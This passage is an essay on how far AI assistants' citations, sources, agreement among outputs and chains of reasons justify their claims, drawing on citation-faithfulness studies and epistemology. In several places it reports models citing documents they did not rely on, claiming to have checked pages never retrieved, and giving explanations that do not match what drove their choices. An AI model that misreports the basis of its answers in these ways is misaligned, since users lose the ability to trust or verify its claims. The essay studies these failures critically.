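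Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations in Command R+, a model that Cohere built to answer with sources. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. A bare phrase doesn't support a claim, so a careful reader wouldn't cite a document for containing it. With the phrase added, the model cited random documents in 12 per cent of cases, documents it had judged relevant but not cited before in 57 per cent, and documents it had cited for something else in 55 per cent.

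Wallat and colleagues take this as evidence of post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then finds a document that supports the answer. But the experiment shows only that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words. It could have taken the answer from one passage and then cited another because the same words appeared there.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the process that decides whether to cite. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The instructions told the model never to cite information it hadn't got from the document. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which pieces switched the citation on or off.

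One important influence on whether the model cited a source was its activity at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but this activity differed depending on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Activity at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. Strengthening the components that favoured citing restored over 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no change in the accuracy of the answers. So in this model, the decision to cite seems to depend heavily on whether the document and question mention the same thing, and may run alongside the process that produces the answer. These results come from one small model and a set of one-fact questions, so they can't show how larger systems decide whether to cite.

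Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the passages had affected the answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask a question and find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
3. Ask the same question again.
4. If the model gives the false number, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original, count it as coming from memory.

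Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of these claims still carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. The rate generally rose with size within a model family, but the largest model had only about 14 billion parameters. The proposed detection method also needs internal probabilities that commercial developers don't release.

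These figures are fairly encouraging for retrieval. When a passage conflicted with the model's memory, the model usually followed the passage, so the passage could be an operative reason for most of the claims in the test. The largest model also responded well in about a quarter of its cases by giving both the passage's date and the date it had learned in training, and flagging that the source looked wrong.

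These rates, however, depend on how the passages are altered. At first, the researchers forgot to change the titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model could get the right year from the title. Fixing this roughly halved the rates. The size of the change matters too. One model answered from memory in 4.6 per cent of cases when the false date was two to five years out and in 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century out. A model may have used the true passage and then reasonably rejected an absurd one. The test also only shows whether a model follows its memory or the passage when the two conflict, and in ordinary use they usually agree.

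Testing a passage's influence by removing it has a similar weakness. *ProvenAI* (2026), which scores correctness, citation and influence separately, counts a source as influential if removing it changes the answer or the citations. But if the model has also learned the fact, or another passage repeats it, removing one source may change nothing. Abbas and colleagues found that removal-based methods distinguished only weakly between answers drawn from memory and answers drawn from passages. Likewise, removing one of a thousand leaflets from the training data leaves the model's warning intact.

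Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, and these did no better than chance at finding the claims that came from memory. They say this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its claim. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it. They had removed the true date from the passages, so the passages did not agree with the claims from memory. The programs missed this mismatch, but a better program might have detected it.

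Their own detector compares the model's predictions with and without the passages. This mostly reveals what the model already knew, which is different from what it used. To see whether a warning label would help, let p be the chance that a flagged citation really is unfaithful, and suppose that missing an unfaithful citation costs c times as much as flagging a good one. On average, a flag gains cp and loses 1 − p, so it is worth having only if

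p > 1/(1 + c).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p must exceed 0.5, and the best they achieved was 0.45.

A user might reasonably ask why any of this matters if the poison centre's page supports the warning. If he reads the page, it may not matter much, because he now has the centre's word and no longer depends on the assistant's. The mere presence of a citation is a different matter. As evidence, its strength depends on the ratio

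P(the system finds an agreeing page | the claim is true) / P(the system finds an agreeing page | the claim is false).

A system that settles on an answer and then looks for agreement may find it whether or not the answer is right, since the web has pages supporting most claims. The ratio is then close to 1, and a footnote that nobody opens adds very little support. Whether a system uses its sources also matters when facts change. If the poison centre corrects its advice, a system that relies on the page will change its answer, but one that answers from memory and then adds links may not.

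*CiteEval* (2025) holds that when a statement comes only from the model's memory, the retrieved passages contain nothing to cite, so it is honest to omit the citation. The user would then know to look for a source himself.

### Pages that are wrong

The experiment with false dates also shows what happens when a system relies on an inaccurate page. For 220 of the claims, one of the models could give the original date without any passages, but for 191 of these it followed the altered passage anyway. If it cited that passage, the citation passed every test so far, and a reader checking it would have found nothing wrong. The page existed, contained the claim, and had changed the answer, probably from a true one to a false one.

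In other cases nothing is wrong with the page, but the system misidentifies what kind of page it is. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and the answer relied on a satirical radio segment without saying it was satire. The link beside it led to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, on health information, treats such errors as separate from missing support. A source must exist, support the claim and be adequate for the user's purpose. In medicine, its adequacy depends on things like the study's design, its date and the patients it covered.

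An assistant could partly make up for weak sources by sounding less sure when it uses them. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models do this, using GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. They took their standard from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of probability. If H is a claim, E a piece of evidence and θ the background knowledge, then

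- E supports H if P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ)
- E counts against H if P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ)
- E is irrelevant to H if the two are equal.

The models answered questions with no evidence, good evidence, or evidence that the researchers had spoiled, and stated how confident they were. Good evidence worked as it should. On science questions, GPT-4o's average confidence rose from 0.925 to 0.986 and its accuracy from 73 to 91.5 per cent. Irrelevant evidence lowered its confidence to 0.861, though it should have made no difference. Passages from the same field distracted the models more than passages on unrelated subjects, so a search that returns related but irrelevant passages may do more harm than one that returns completely unrelated ones.

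Conflicting evidence produced stranger results. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 when the evidence was wrong, while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent. GPT-4o became less confident, as the researchers thought it should. But these averages measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If a model mistakenly relies on a false passage and changes its answer, greater confidence in the new answer may be consistent with that reliance.

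Kim and colleagues also varied how reliable the evidence looked, for instance by crediting it to a reputable authority or to an anonymous post online. The models generally stated higher confidence when the source looked more reliable, but their accuracy didn't always improve. A confident tone may therefore indicate that the model has found an authoritative-looking page, but the user still has to check whether the page is reliable.

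### Past the page

A page is usually someone's report of what they learned elsewhere, so the user can ask what supports its claims, just as he asked about the assistant's. Gemini's answer about Musk also attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page, without giving a link. The EBU's researchers found that Wikipedia credited the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The article may well explain who made the claim and on what grounds, so the chain might still have good support, but a reader without a subscription can't check.

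Other chains return to their start. In 2008, Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014, an American student called Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up after he and his brother mistook some coatis for aardvarks on holiday. British newspapers and a book from a university press began to use the name. Wikipedia's article then cited a newspaper as the source for it.

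A reader who checked the footnote would have found a real newspaper using the name. To detect the circle, the reader would have had to compare dates and notice that nobody seemed to have used the name before the edit. Doyle's reason maintenance system, which requires a noncircular argument for every claim, would have rejected the name if someone had entered all the links. But neither page showed that the newspaper had taken the name from Wikipedia.

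A name is correct if enough people use it, so the joke became partly true as people repeated it. But if a cleaning website claims that chloramine gas is harmless and a hundred others copy it, the gas will still injure people.

Language models can close such circles faster, since they can write pages as well as read them. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with articles generated by its Grok model. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in answers to some of the newspaper's test questions. The test can't show how common this is, but in those answers one company's model used another's output as a source. A false detail can also pass from one model to another through training text, but with retrieval it can spread as soon as a search engine finds the page.

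A page written by a model can still be useful if, for example, it summarises the poison centre's advice accurately and gives a link the user can follow. But the model has never smelled chloramine or treated a patient, so if its page gives no source, there is no author whose experience could end the chain.

### Taking someone's word for it

A retrieved page can end the chain only if the people behind it observed or measured what they report, or had the authority to settle it. A poison centre that has handled calls about the mixture meets this condition when it reports what happened to the callers, but a blog that repeats the centre's warning does not, even if the wording is identical.

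A source's standing also depends on the claim it is used to support. Gemini added words to a quotation from the satirical segment, and the EBU could show this by comparing the quotation with Radio France's own transcript. Justification can reasonably stop at that transcript when the claim is about what somebody said on a Radio France programme, but the transcript is no help in establishing whether Musk gave a Nazi salute. Similarly, the text of a safety regulation settles what the regulation requires, but the regulation may be based on mistaken chemistry.

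The best defence of stopping sooner is that people routinely do. Hardly anyone who knows that chloramine is toxic has read a study of it. They heard it from a parent or read it on a bottle. If we say that they know it, it seems unfair to demand that an assistant's claim be traced back to a laboratory.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, gives an example that helps test this defence. A friend who is usually right tells you that the main road is closed, and you believe her. You might instead have heard it from a new neighbour you know nothing about. Reductionists about testimony would let you believe the friend but not the neighbour, while their opponents would let you believe both. Elizabeth Fricker, a prominent reductionist, calls it gullible to presume that a speaker is trustworthy, and thinks a hearer should always consider whether the speaker is sincere and competent.

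Reductionism's demands are harder for the assistant to meet, but people struggle to meet them too. DuVall notes that we seldom have evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on further testimony. I may trust the poison centre because doctors recommend it, but I have taken somebody's word that they are doctors. If depending on further testimony disqualifies the assistant's source, it also disqualifies most of what I know.

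DuVall argues that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible ordinary testifier. This is compatible with the defence, which only requires the assistant to pass on testimony from the poison centre. A man who sends his neighbour to the nurse has done enough to answer her question, even if he knows no chemistry, and an assistant that links to the centre helps its user in the same way.

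So the defence succeeds for some pages, because a claim's support can properly end in someone's word if that person was in a position to know. But the audits show that assistants often misreport pages, so the user should read the page before relying on the assistant's account of it. Even then, he can't learn from the page what the search program left out. He would have the same problem with a human friend who passed on one report and didn't mention five that contradict it.

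The defence also doesn't extend to every page a search returns. In each of the human examples, the speaker could have learned the truth from something outside the conversation, as the friend might have by driving past the barriers. An anonymous page about the gas may come from a toxicologist, or from a person or program that copied another anonymous page. Until the user knows which, he can't rely on it as he relies on the poison centre.

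How far someone needs to trace a claim depends partly on who they are. A householder deciding what to pour into a bucket can stop at the centre's page, but the toxicologist who revises that page next year has to look further, because the centre may have got its warning from her.

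## Can agreement among a system's claims justify any of them?

A toxicologist who checks the evidence for the poison centre's warning will find measurements of the gas, records of injured cleaners, a theory of how chlorine compounds react and calibration records for the instruments. No single observation supports all the rest, and she will trust each piece of evidence partly because it fits the others. Coherentists think justification generally works this way. An assistant can also offer agreement as a reason to believe its claims. Its claims about bleach fit together, and it may give the same answer when a user asks the same question ten times. How much this agreement supports the claims depends on why they agree.

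### Support from a whole system

Laurence BonJour gave coherentism its most developed form in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He held that a whole system of beliefs is justified first, by its coherence, and that each belief gets its justification from the system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, this differs from the circular argument that Sextus attacked.

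Critics reply that this only hides the circle, since the system is coherent because its members support one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the coherentist's answer that the bricks in an arch also hold one another up. Critics need to explain what is wrong with mutual support, because simply insisting that beliefs can't work the same way assumes what they were supposed to prove.

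Coherence requires more than consistency. "Joan is sitting", "2 + 2 = 4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday" are consistent, but none of them supports the others. "Moe is wincing", "Moe is yelling 'that hurts'" and "Moe is in pain" fit together well, because the pain would explain the wincing and yelling. BonJour required a coherent system to be logically consistent. He also held that a system is more coherent if its beliefs don't make one another improbable, if many strong inferences connect them, if it doesn't divide into unconnected parts, and if it leaves few anomalies unexplained.

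He did not say how to combine these into one judgement. Counting connections also favours large systems, which have more possible connections. An assistant's long answer could therefore look better supported than a short one just because it is longer. One repair is to divide the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

It is also unclear which of a model's claims make up its system, since what it writes in one conversation may conflict with what it writes in another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a simple logical language. The models often wrote proofs containing errors that they rejected when shown the same step alone. Even the best models had this problem. A proof can therefore look coherent even though the model that wrote it would reject part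 of it in another conversation.

### A coherent fiction

The isolation objection to coherentism is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system can be perfectly coherent without any contact with the world. Suppose a user asks an assistant about "veltrine", a cleaning fluid that doesn't exist. The assistant could write a complete safety sheet describing the fluid's smell, its boiling point, the symptoms it causes and how it causes them, and every line might fit the others perfectly.

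A closely related objection is that any coherent system has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it. A second safety sheet could describe veltrine as harmless. If coherence were enough for justification, someone who believed either sheet would be justified, so coherence could hardly be a sign of truth.

BonJour's reply relied on what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs. Someone who looks at her desk finds herself believing that a red book is there, without inferring it from anything. The belief comes from outside her system, but on BonJour's view its justification still comes from inside, because she also believes that it arose spontaneously and that beliefs of this kind are usually true. His Observation Requirement is that a system must treat a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs as likely to be true. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's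 The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, sets out the four conditions that BonJour eventually placed on a justified empirical belief:

1. It belongs to a system that somebody actually holds, and that stays coherent over the long run.
2. The system meets the Observation Requirement.
3. The system is highly coherent, and more so than any alternative that meets the Observation Requirement.
4. The believer grasps that the system is this coherent, and this is ultimately why she keeps the belief.

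The safety sheet for veltrine fails the first condition because nobody has believed it for years while continuing to check it against what they observe. BonJour expected that an invented system would not stay coherent under years of such checking.

An assistant that answers from its parameters alone also has trouble meeting these conditions, because nothing new reaches it from the world after training. Search results and tool outputs more closely resemble spontaneous beliefs. They come from outside the assistant and aren't inferred from its other claims, and a particular database can have a good record. If a hazard database listed bleach and ammonia as compatible, the result would conflict with the rest of the assistant's answer, and the assistant would have to explain the conflict or change the answer.

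But BonJour's reply has a gap, which he eventually admitted. Hauptli points out that BonJour at one point claims in the book only that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world". A system can contain the belief that it keeps receiving observations without receiving any. BonJour initially answered that a believer would notice if the spontaneous beliefs failed to occur, but this relies on her direct awareness of her own beliefs, which a coherentist is not entitled to assume. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he conceded that countless rival systems could each include the claim that they had passed the test of observation. He gave up pure coherentism, although he still thought the correct theory would have a large coherentist component.

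Assistants sometimes cite pages that no program retrieved, so the input is only apparent. An assistant might write "I checked the poison centre's page", and the sentence would be consistent with the rest of its answer even if it were false. Only a record of what the software did can show whether the sentence is true, and that record is not one of the assistant's claims.

### Clues and crossing words

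Susan Haack thought that both sides were partly right. In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) she defended a view she called foundherentism. On this view, justification requires experience, but no belief has to rest on experience alone, and beliefs can support one another. She compared justification to solving a crossword puzzle, where the clues correspond to experience and the words already filled in correspond to a person's existing beliefs.

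Tramel (2008) lists three things a crossword solver considers: how well a possible answer fits its clue and the words that cross it, how well those crossing words fit their own clues and neighbours, and how much of the crossing material the solver has filled in. When Haack applied this to beliefs, she required the supporting beliefs to have support of their own, apart from the belief in question. The textbooks and the poison centres can then support each other, as long as each also has support that doesn't come from the other.

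The crossword also shows how a coherent set of claims can be wrong. Three wrong words may happen to fit together, and a fourth may fit all three. The solver finds the mistake by going back to a clue. The web pages that wrongly name chlorine as the product of bleach and ammonia agree with one another in the same way, and a chemist could find the error by analyzing the gas.

BonJour liked the general shape of this view but thought Haack had skipped the hardest step. Unlike a crossword clue, the experience of seeing a rabbit is not already in words. Haack represented the evidence of experience by a sentence, for instance that the person is in the state someone would normally be in when looking at a rabbit three feet away in good light. BonJour asked what justifies the person in describing her experience that way, which brings back Sellars's dilemma about inputs without content.

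A language model that works on text has a different problem. Everything it receives is already in words, so it has to distinguish the clues from the entries that other people have filled in. A laboratory report by the person who measured the gas can serve as a clue, but blog posts that repeat the report are only further entries.

### How much agreement is worth

The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the best-known case that agreement can justify claims in 1946. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone might be weak evidence, but there are so many possible false stories that the witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. If they agree, the story is probably true.

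We can calculate the effect in a simple case. Suppose a question has five possible answers, (A) to (E), each equally likely to be right. A model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and each of the four wrong answers with probability 0.1. Two outputs both give (B).

If (B) is right, the probability that both choose it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If (B) is wrong, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Before anyone answered, (B) had a probability of 0.2. So, by Bayes's theorem,

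P(B is right | both choose B) = (0.2 × 0.36) / (0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.072 / 0.080 = 0.9.

One output alone gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6, so independent agreement raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9.

Now suppose that the second output copies the first 80 per cent of the time and answers independently otherwise. Once the first output has chosen (B), the second will choose it too with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if (B) is right, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it is wrong. The second output's agreement was almost as likely either way, so it tells us little:

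P(B is right | both choose B) = (0.6 × 0.92) / (0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.82) = 0.552 / 0.880 ≈ 0.63.

Finally, suppose that the outputs are independent but each is right one time in five, which is no better than guessing. Each then gives every answer with probability 0.2, whichever is right. Both answer (B) with probability 0.04 whether or not it is right, so the probability that (B) is right stays at 0.2. If each is right one time in ten, which is worse than guessing, their agreement lowers the probability that the shared answer is right from 0.1 to about 0.05.

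Agreement therefore amplifies credibility that the outputs already have, but does not create any. As Lewis saw, the outputs can need very little initial credibility when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the question has a thousand possible answers instead of five, and each output is right one time in ten, which is a hundred times better than guessing. Suppose also that errors are spread evenly over the 999 wrong answers. If two independent outputs agree, their shared answer is right with a probability of about 0.92.

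Agreement between independent witnesses does not support a claim if their individual reports have no credibility, when credibility and independence are defined in the usual probabilistic way. Erik Olsson proved this in 2002, against BonJour's claim that independent witnesses need no initial credibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two reports of it. If neither report has any credibility alone, then P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A), so each report is equally likely whether A is true or false. If the reports are also independent once we fix whether A is true, then the pair is equally likely either way too, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

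Some philosophers have tried to defend coherentism against this proof. Michael Huemer, who published an earlier version of it, now thinks that it misstates both independence and the lack of credibility. His replacement conditions allow coherence to create justification, but he has not shown that they guarantee it. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche argues that coherentists never had to deny that single reports have credibility. They deny only that a belief can be justified without being inferred from other beliefs. Roche's reply may well save the theory, but an auditor would still need evidence that each output is better than a guess, and agreement among the outputs can't provide that evidence.

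Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable one, even if the reports are independent, equally reliable and better than guessing. They constructed two sets of three claims such that one set is more probable if the sources are not very reliable, and the other is more probable if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing.

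These proofs show that a more coherent set of claims isn't always more probable, but coherence can still be a useful sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually the more probable one, for almost all of the main measures of coherence. Incoherence is useful too, since two contradictory claims can't both be true.

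### Asking the same model again

Developers already use agreement to improve models' answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so that each attempt could follow a different line of reasoning. They then took the most common final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. This majority vote was more accurate on arithmetic and common-sense questions than a single attempt, and has since become a standard technique.

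Voting works when the right answer is the model's most likely one, even if its probability is below one half. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3. A single attempt is usually wrong, but the right answer will almost certainly win a vote among a thousand attempts. If the model instead gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, the wrong answer will almost certainly win. A large vote identifies the model's most likely answer but gives no further information about whether that answer is right.

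The calculation for independent witnesses does not apply to these votes, because the attempts all depend on the same parameters. This is true even though the software makes a fresh random choice for each attempt. In an extreme case, a model might always give the right answer to 60 per cent of questions and always give one wrong answer to each of the others. Each output is then right with probability 0.6, and an answer that a thousand outputs agree on is no more likely to be right. This is common-cause agreement, which comes from a shared origin and not from independent access to the truth.

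Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used disagreement instead, in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). They sampled several answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning, by checking whether each answer implied the other. "Chloramine" and "it gives off chloramine gas" would go into one group, although the words differ. They then calculated

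H = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the share of the probability that belongs to group g. This quantity, semantic entropy, is zero if every answer means the same and grows as the meanings scatter. For example, if eight of ten equally weighted answers say chloramine and two say chlorine, H is about 0.50, using natural logarithms. High entropy turned out to be a good sign that an answer was wrong.

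The method detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that a different random choice would have produced a different answer. They did not claim that it would catch errors a model makes consistently, such as those it learned from its training text. If all ten answers say that bleach and ammonia produce chlorine, the entropy is zero and the answer is still wrong. High entropy is therefore a reason for doubt, but entropy can be low either because the model knows the answer or because it has learned a mistake well.

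Wen, Ankner and colleagues went further in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) and used coherence in place of human teaching. They wanted to train models to judge things like whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, without any labels from people. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. For a set of examples x with labels y, the score is

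α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search goes like this:

1. Label a few examples at random.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
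3. Look for contradictions and change labels to remove them where this improves the score.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. Sometimes keep it even if the score is lower, so that the search doesn't get stuck, but do this less often as time goes on.
5. Repeat with more examples, and finally train the model on the labels.

Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on the correct labels, and better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels, on tests of mathematical correctness, common misconceptions and the helpfulness of answers. Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant did better than a version trained with human labels.

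This result may not support coherentism, even though the labels came only from mutual fit. If the probability argument is right, the search worked because the model's judgements were already better than guesses. The model had learned a good deal about mathematics and common misconceptions from text that people wrote, and the search combined its many weak judgements into stronger ones. The search could do the same for mistakes if the model had learned a consistent set of them.

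The limits that Wen and colleagues report fit this explanation. When they made up an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at finding it. Nothing the model had learned pointed to that preference, so there was no credibility to amplify. The first part of the score also favours giving every example the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict from one another. Coherentists will recognise this problem, and the search needs the penalty for contradictions to rule it out. The method is also unsuitable for long texts, because many examples must fit into the model's context at once.

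### Different models with the same mistakes

An auditor who asks models from several companies might avoid the problem of shared parameters, but a mistake the models share may still have a single origin. The models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and developers often train one model on another's output.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the results of several hundred models on multiple-choice tests, along with a task about screening job applicants. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than they would have by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made especially similar errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

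The worked case shows how much this matters. If two models are each right with probability p, independently of each other, and two wrong answers coincide with probability s, then the probability that a shared answer is right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²s).

With p = 0.6 and errors spread evenly over four wrong answers, s is 0.25 and the result is 0.9, as before. If s is 0.5, the result falls to about 0.82, and if the models always make the same mistake, it falls to about 0.69. It falls further, towards 0.6, if the models also tend to fail on the same questions.

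Shared errors of the first kind matter less when the models are better. With p = 0.9, the result is still about 0.99 even if s is 1. So agreement between two strong models is usually good evidence, but mostly because each is rarely wrong. If they fail on exactly the same questions, the second model's agreement adds nothing to the 0.9 from the first model alone.

Some of the shared errors may also be harmless. A badly written question may have one tempting wrong answer that would attract independent people too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will appear to share a mistake.

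*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) compared what many models write when a request has no single right answer. Asked for a metaphor about time, models from different companies kept producing versions of "time is a river". No fact about time makes this the correct metaphor, so the models can't have agreed by each finding the truth independently. The agreement must come from something they share, such as their training text. The result doesn't show how often models share factual errors, but it shows that agreement between different companies' models can easily have a common cause.

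A second opinion is therefore more useful when it comes from a source that would probably make different mistakes. A chemist's measurement of the gas is a better check on the assistant's warning than another assistant's answer, even if both assistants are usually right about chemistry.

### When a good explanation is wrong

Agreement can also exist within one answer, between a recommendation and the explanation for it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared such explanations with measurements in two technical tasks, mainly using Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model read measurements, gave a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and saw the result.

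The first task, compiler optimization, was to make ten small programs run faster. The model could choose among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. It received only rough signs of what was happening inside the processor, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory (the "cache miss rate"). The second task, hyperparameter tuning, was to adjust the settings used to train another model, a small image classifier. The model doing the tuning could choose among 24 changes, and it received direct measurements of how well the classifier's training was going.

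| Task | Changes that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimization | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

The difference between the last two figures is the 61-point swing that the paper emphasises, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91 points. In the compiler task, the model often improved a program for reasons other than the ones it gave. On one program it proposed to reduce cache misses by processing several numbers at once. The program sped up by just over 1 per cent at best, but the miss rate hardly moved from 22.17 per cent. In the tuning task, the model worked out that a change of training method had made training unstable. It then chose a remedy that didn't fix the problem, and the classifier's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

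Chacón Sartori concludes that coherence is not enough for justification, because the compiler explanations were coherent but fewer than half of the hypotheses matched the measurements. However, he did not measure coherence. He assumed it was constant because the model had to write its reasoning in a fixed format, which he thinks enforces consistency. BonJour required much more than consistency, including that a system stay coherent as observations come in. The cache readings were such observations, and an explanation that conflicts with them is less coherent by his standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence against trusting an explanation just because it is internally coherent, but weaker evidence against BonJour's view.

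He also argues that the tuning results count against foundationalism, because the model had direct access to the measurements and still chose badly. But a foundationalist can accept these results, because her theory is about what justifies a belief, and the model's beliefs about the problem were right 90 per cent of the time. The results do support his further requirement that an agent's actions should depend on its explanation, which extends the idea of basing from beliefs to actions.

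The figures should be read with some caution. A hypothesis counted as correct if the relevant measurement changed as predicted, which could happen by coincidence, and a correct hypothesis could fail if its effect was too small to measure. Chacón Sartori estimates the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 points. In an appendix, he varies how much history the model sees and reports an average success rate of at most 33.3 per cent for changes to the compiler programs. He does not explain why this is so far below 72 per cent.

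Two tasks also can't show what caused the swing. Chacón Sartori suggests it depends on how much the model could observe, but the tasks also differed in the number of available changes and in how much reliable advice about them the training text contained. He accepts that the two tasks show only that such a reversal can happen. A better test would hide some measurements in the tuning task and leave everything else the same, to see whether the model's explanations became less accurate but stayed just as fluent.

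## Can the reasons go on without end?

A user who has seen the assistant's sources and heard that they agree can still ask why he should believe them. Each time he asks, the assistant will almost always give another reason. Sextus thought that such a series establishes nothing because it has no starting point. Infinitists disagree, and a language model might seem unusually well suited to supplying the endless reasons they require.

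### Klein's case for infinitism

Peter Klein began to defend infinitism in 1998, when it had almost no supporters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view places two conditions on reasons:

1. No reason for a claim may be the claim itself, or a longer statement that includes it.
2. No reason is good enough unless there is a further reason for it.

The first condition, which most philosophers accept, rules out circular reasoning, and the second rules out stopping points. If both are right, a justified claim needs an unending series of reasons in which none repeats.

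Klein defends the second condition in *Infinitism* by imagining a "Wednesday foundationalist", who thinks that beliefs formed on a Wednesday need no support. Nobody holds this view, because nobody has reason to think that Wednesday's beliefs are true more often than Friday's. Real foundationalists choose a better property, such as coming from a reliable faculty. But someone can ask whether beliefs with that property are likely to be true. If the foundationalist says no, or that she doesn't know, her stopping point looks arbitrary. If she says yes, she has given a further reason and the chain has continued.

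Foundationalists object that a belief can be justified even if the believer has no justification for thinking it is justified. Klein agrees that the proposition she believes can be justified without this further justification. But he says the questioner is challenging her entitlement to keep believing it, so she becomes less entitled to the belief if she cannot answer.

This shows at most that she needs a further reason once somebody asks for one. Fumerton (2014), in *Infinitism* (which shares its title with Klein's chapter), allows that infinitists may plausibly explain what makes a belief defensible, but not what makes it justified. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, adds that a foundationalist can strengthen a questioned claim just as well as an infinitist can. The foundationalist could, for instance, explain why her faculties are reliable while maintaining that her belief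 was justified before anyone asked.

Infinitism requires a person to give only "enough" of the reasons, and how many that is depends on the context. A man about to clean his bath may be satisfied by the label on the bottle, but a toxicologist writing the poison centre's advice should go further. Each extra reason makes a belief somewhat better justified, but no belief is completely justified, because someone can always ask a further question. Klein admits that he has not worked out what counts as enough.

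He also limits infinitism to knowledge that involves reasoning. A calculator might know that 2 + 2 = 4, and a greyhound might know that its master is calling, but neither can reason in support of what it knows. An assistant with a good record of answering questions about household chemicals might have this simpler kind of knowledge without any chain of reasons, and infinitism is about what reasoning can add to it.

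### Objections and replies

Aristotle objected that nobody can work through an infinite series. Klein replies that nobody has to, since the reasons need only be available. Someone who can add can answer any addition problem without having stored infinitely many answers. But addition follows a rule, and no such rule produces reasons for thinking that chloramine is toxic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ordinary contexts never demand more than about ten reasons, so infinitists have no convincing example of a series that continues without end.

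Heikkilä (2018) constructs an artificial endless chain of reasons in *A mathematical theory of truth and an application to the regress problem*. Let Z be a set whose only member is ω, the smallest infinite ordinal. Every member of Z is greater than 0 because every member is greater than 1, which is true because every member is greater than 2, and so on without end. Each statement follows from the next and all of them are true, so endless chains are at least logically possible. But anyone who believes these statements probably believes them because she knows what Z contains, in which case a single reason supports them all.

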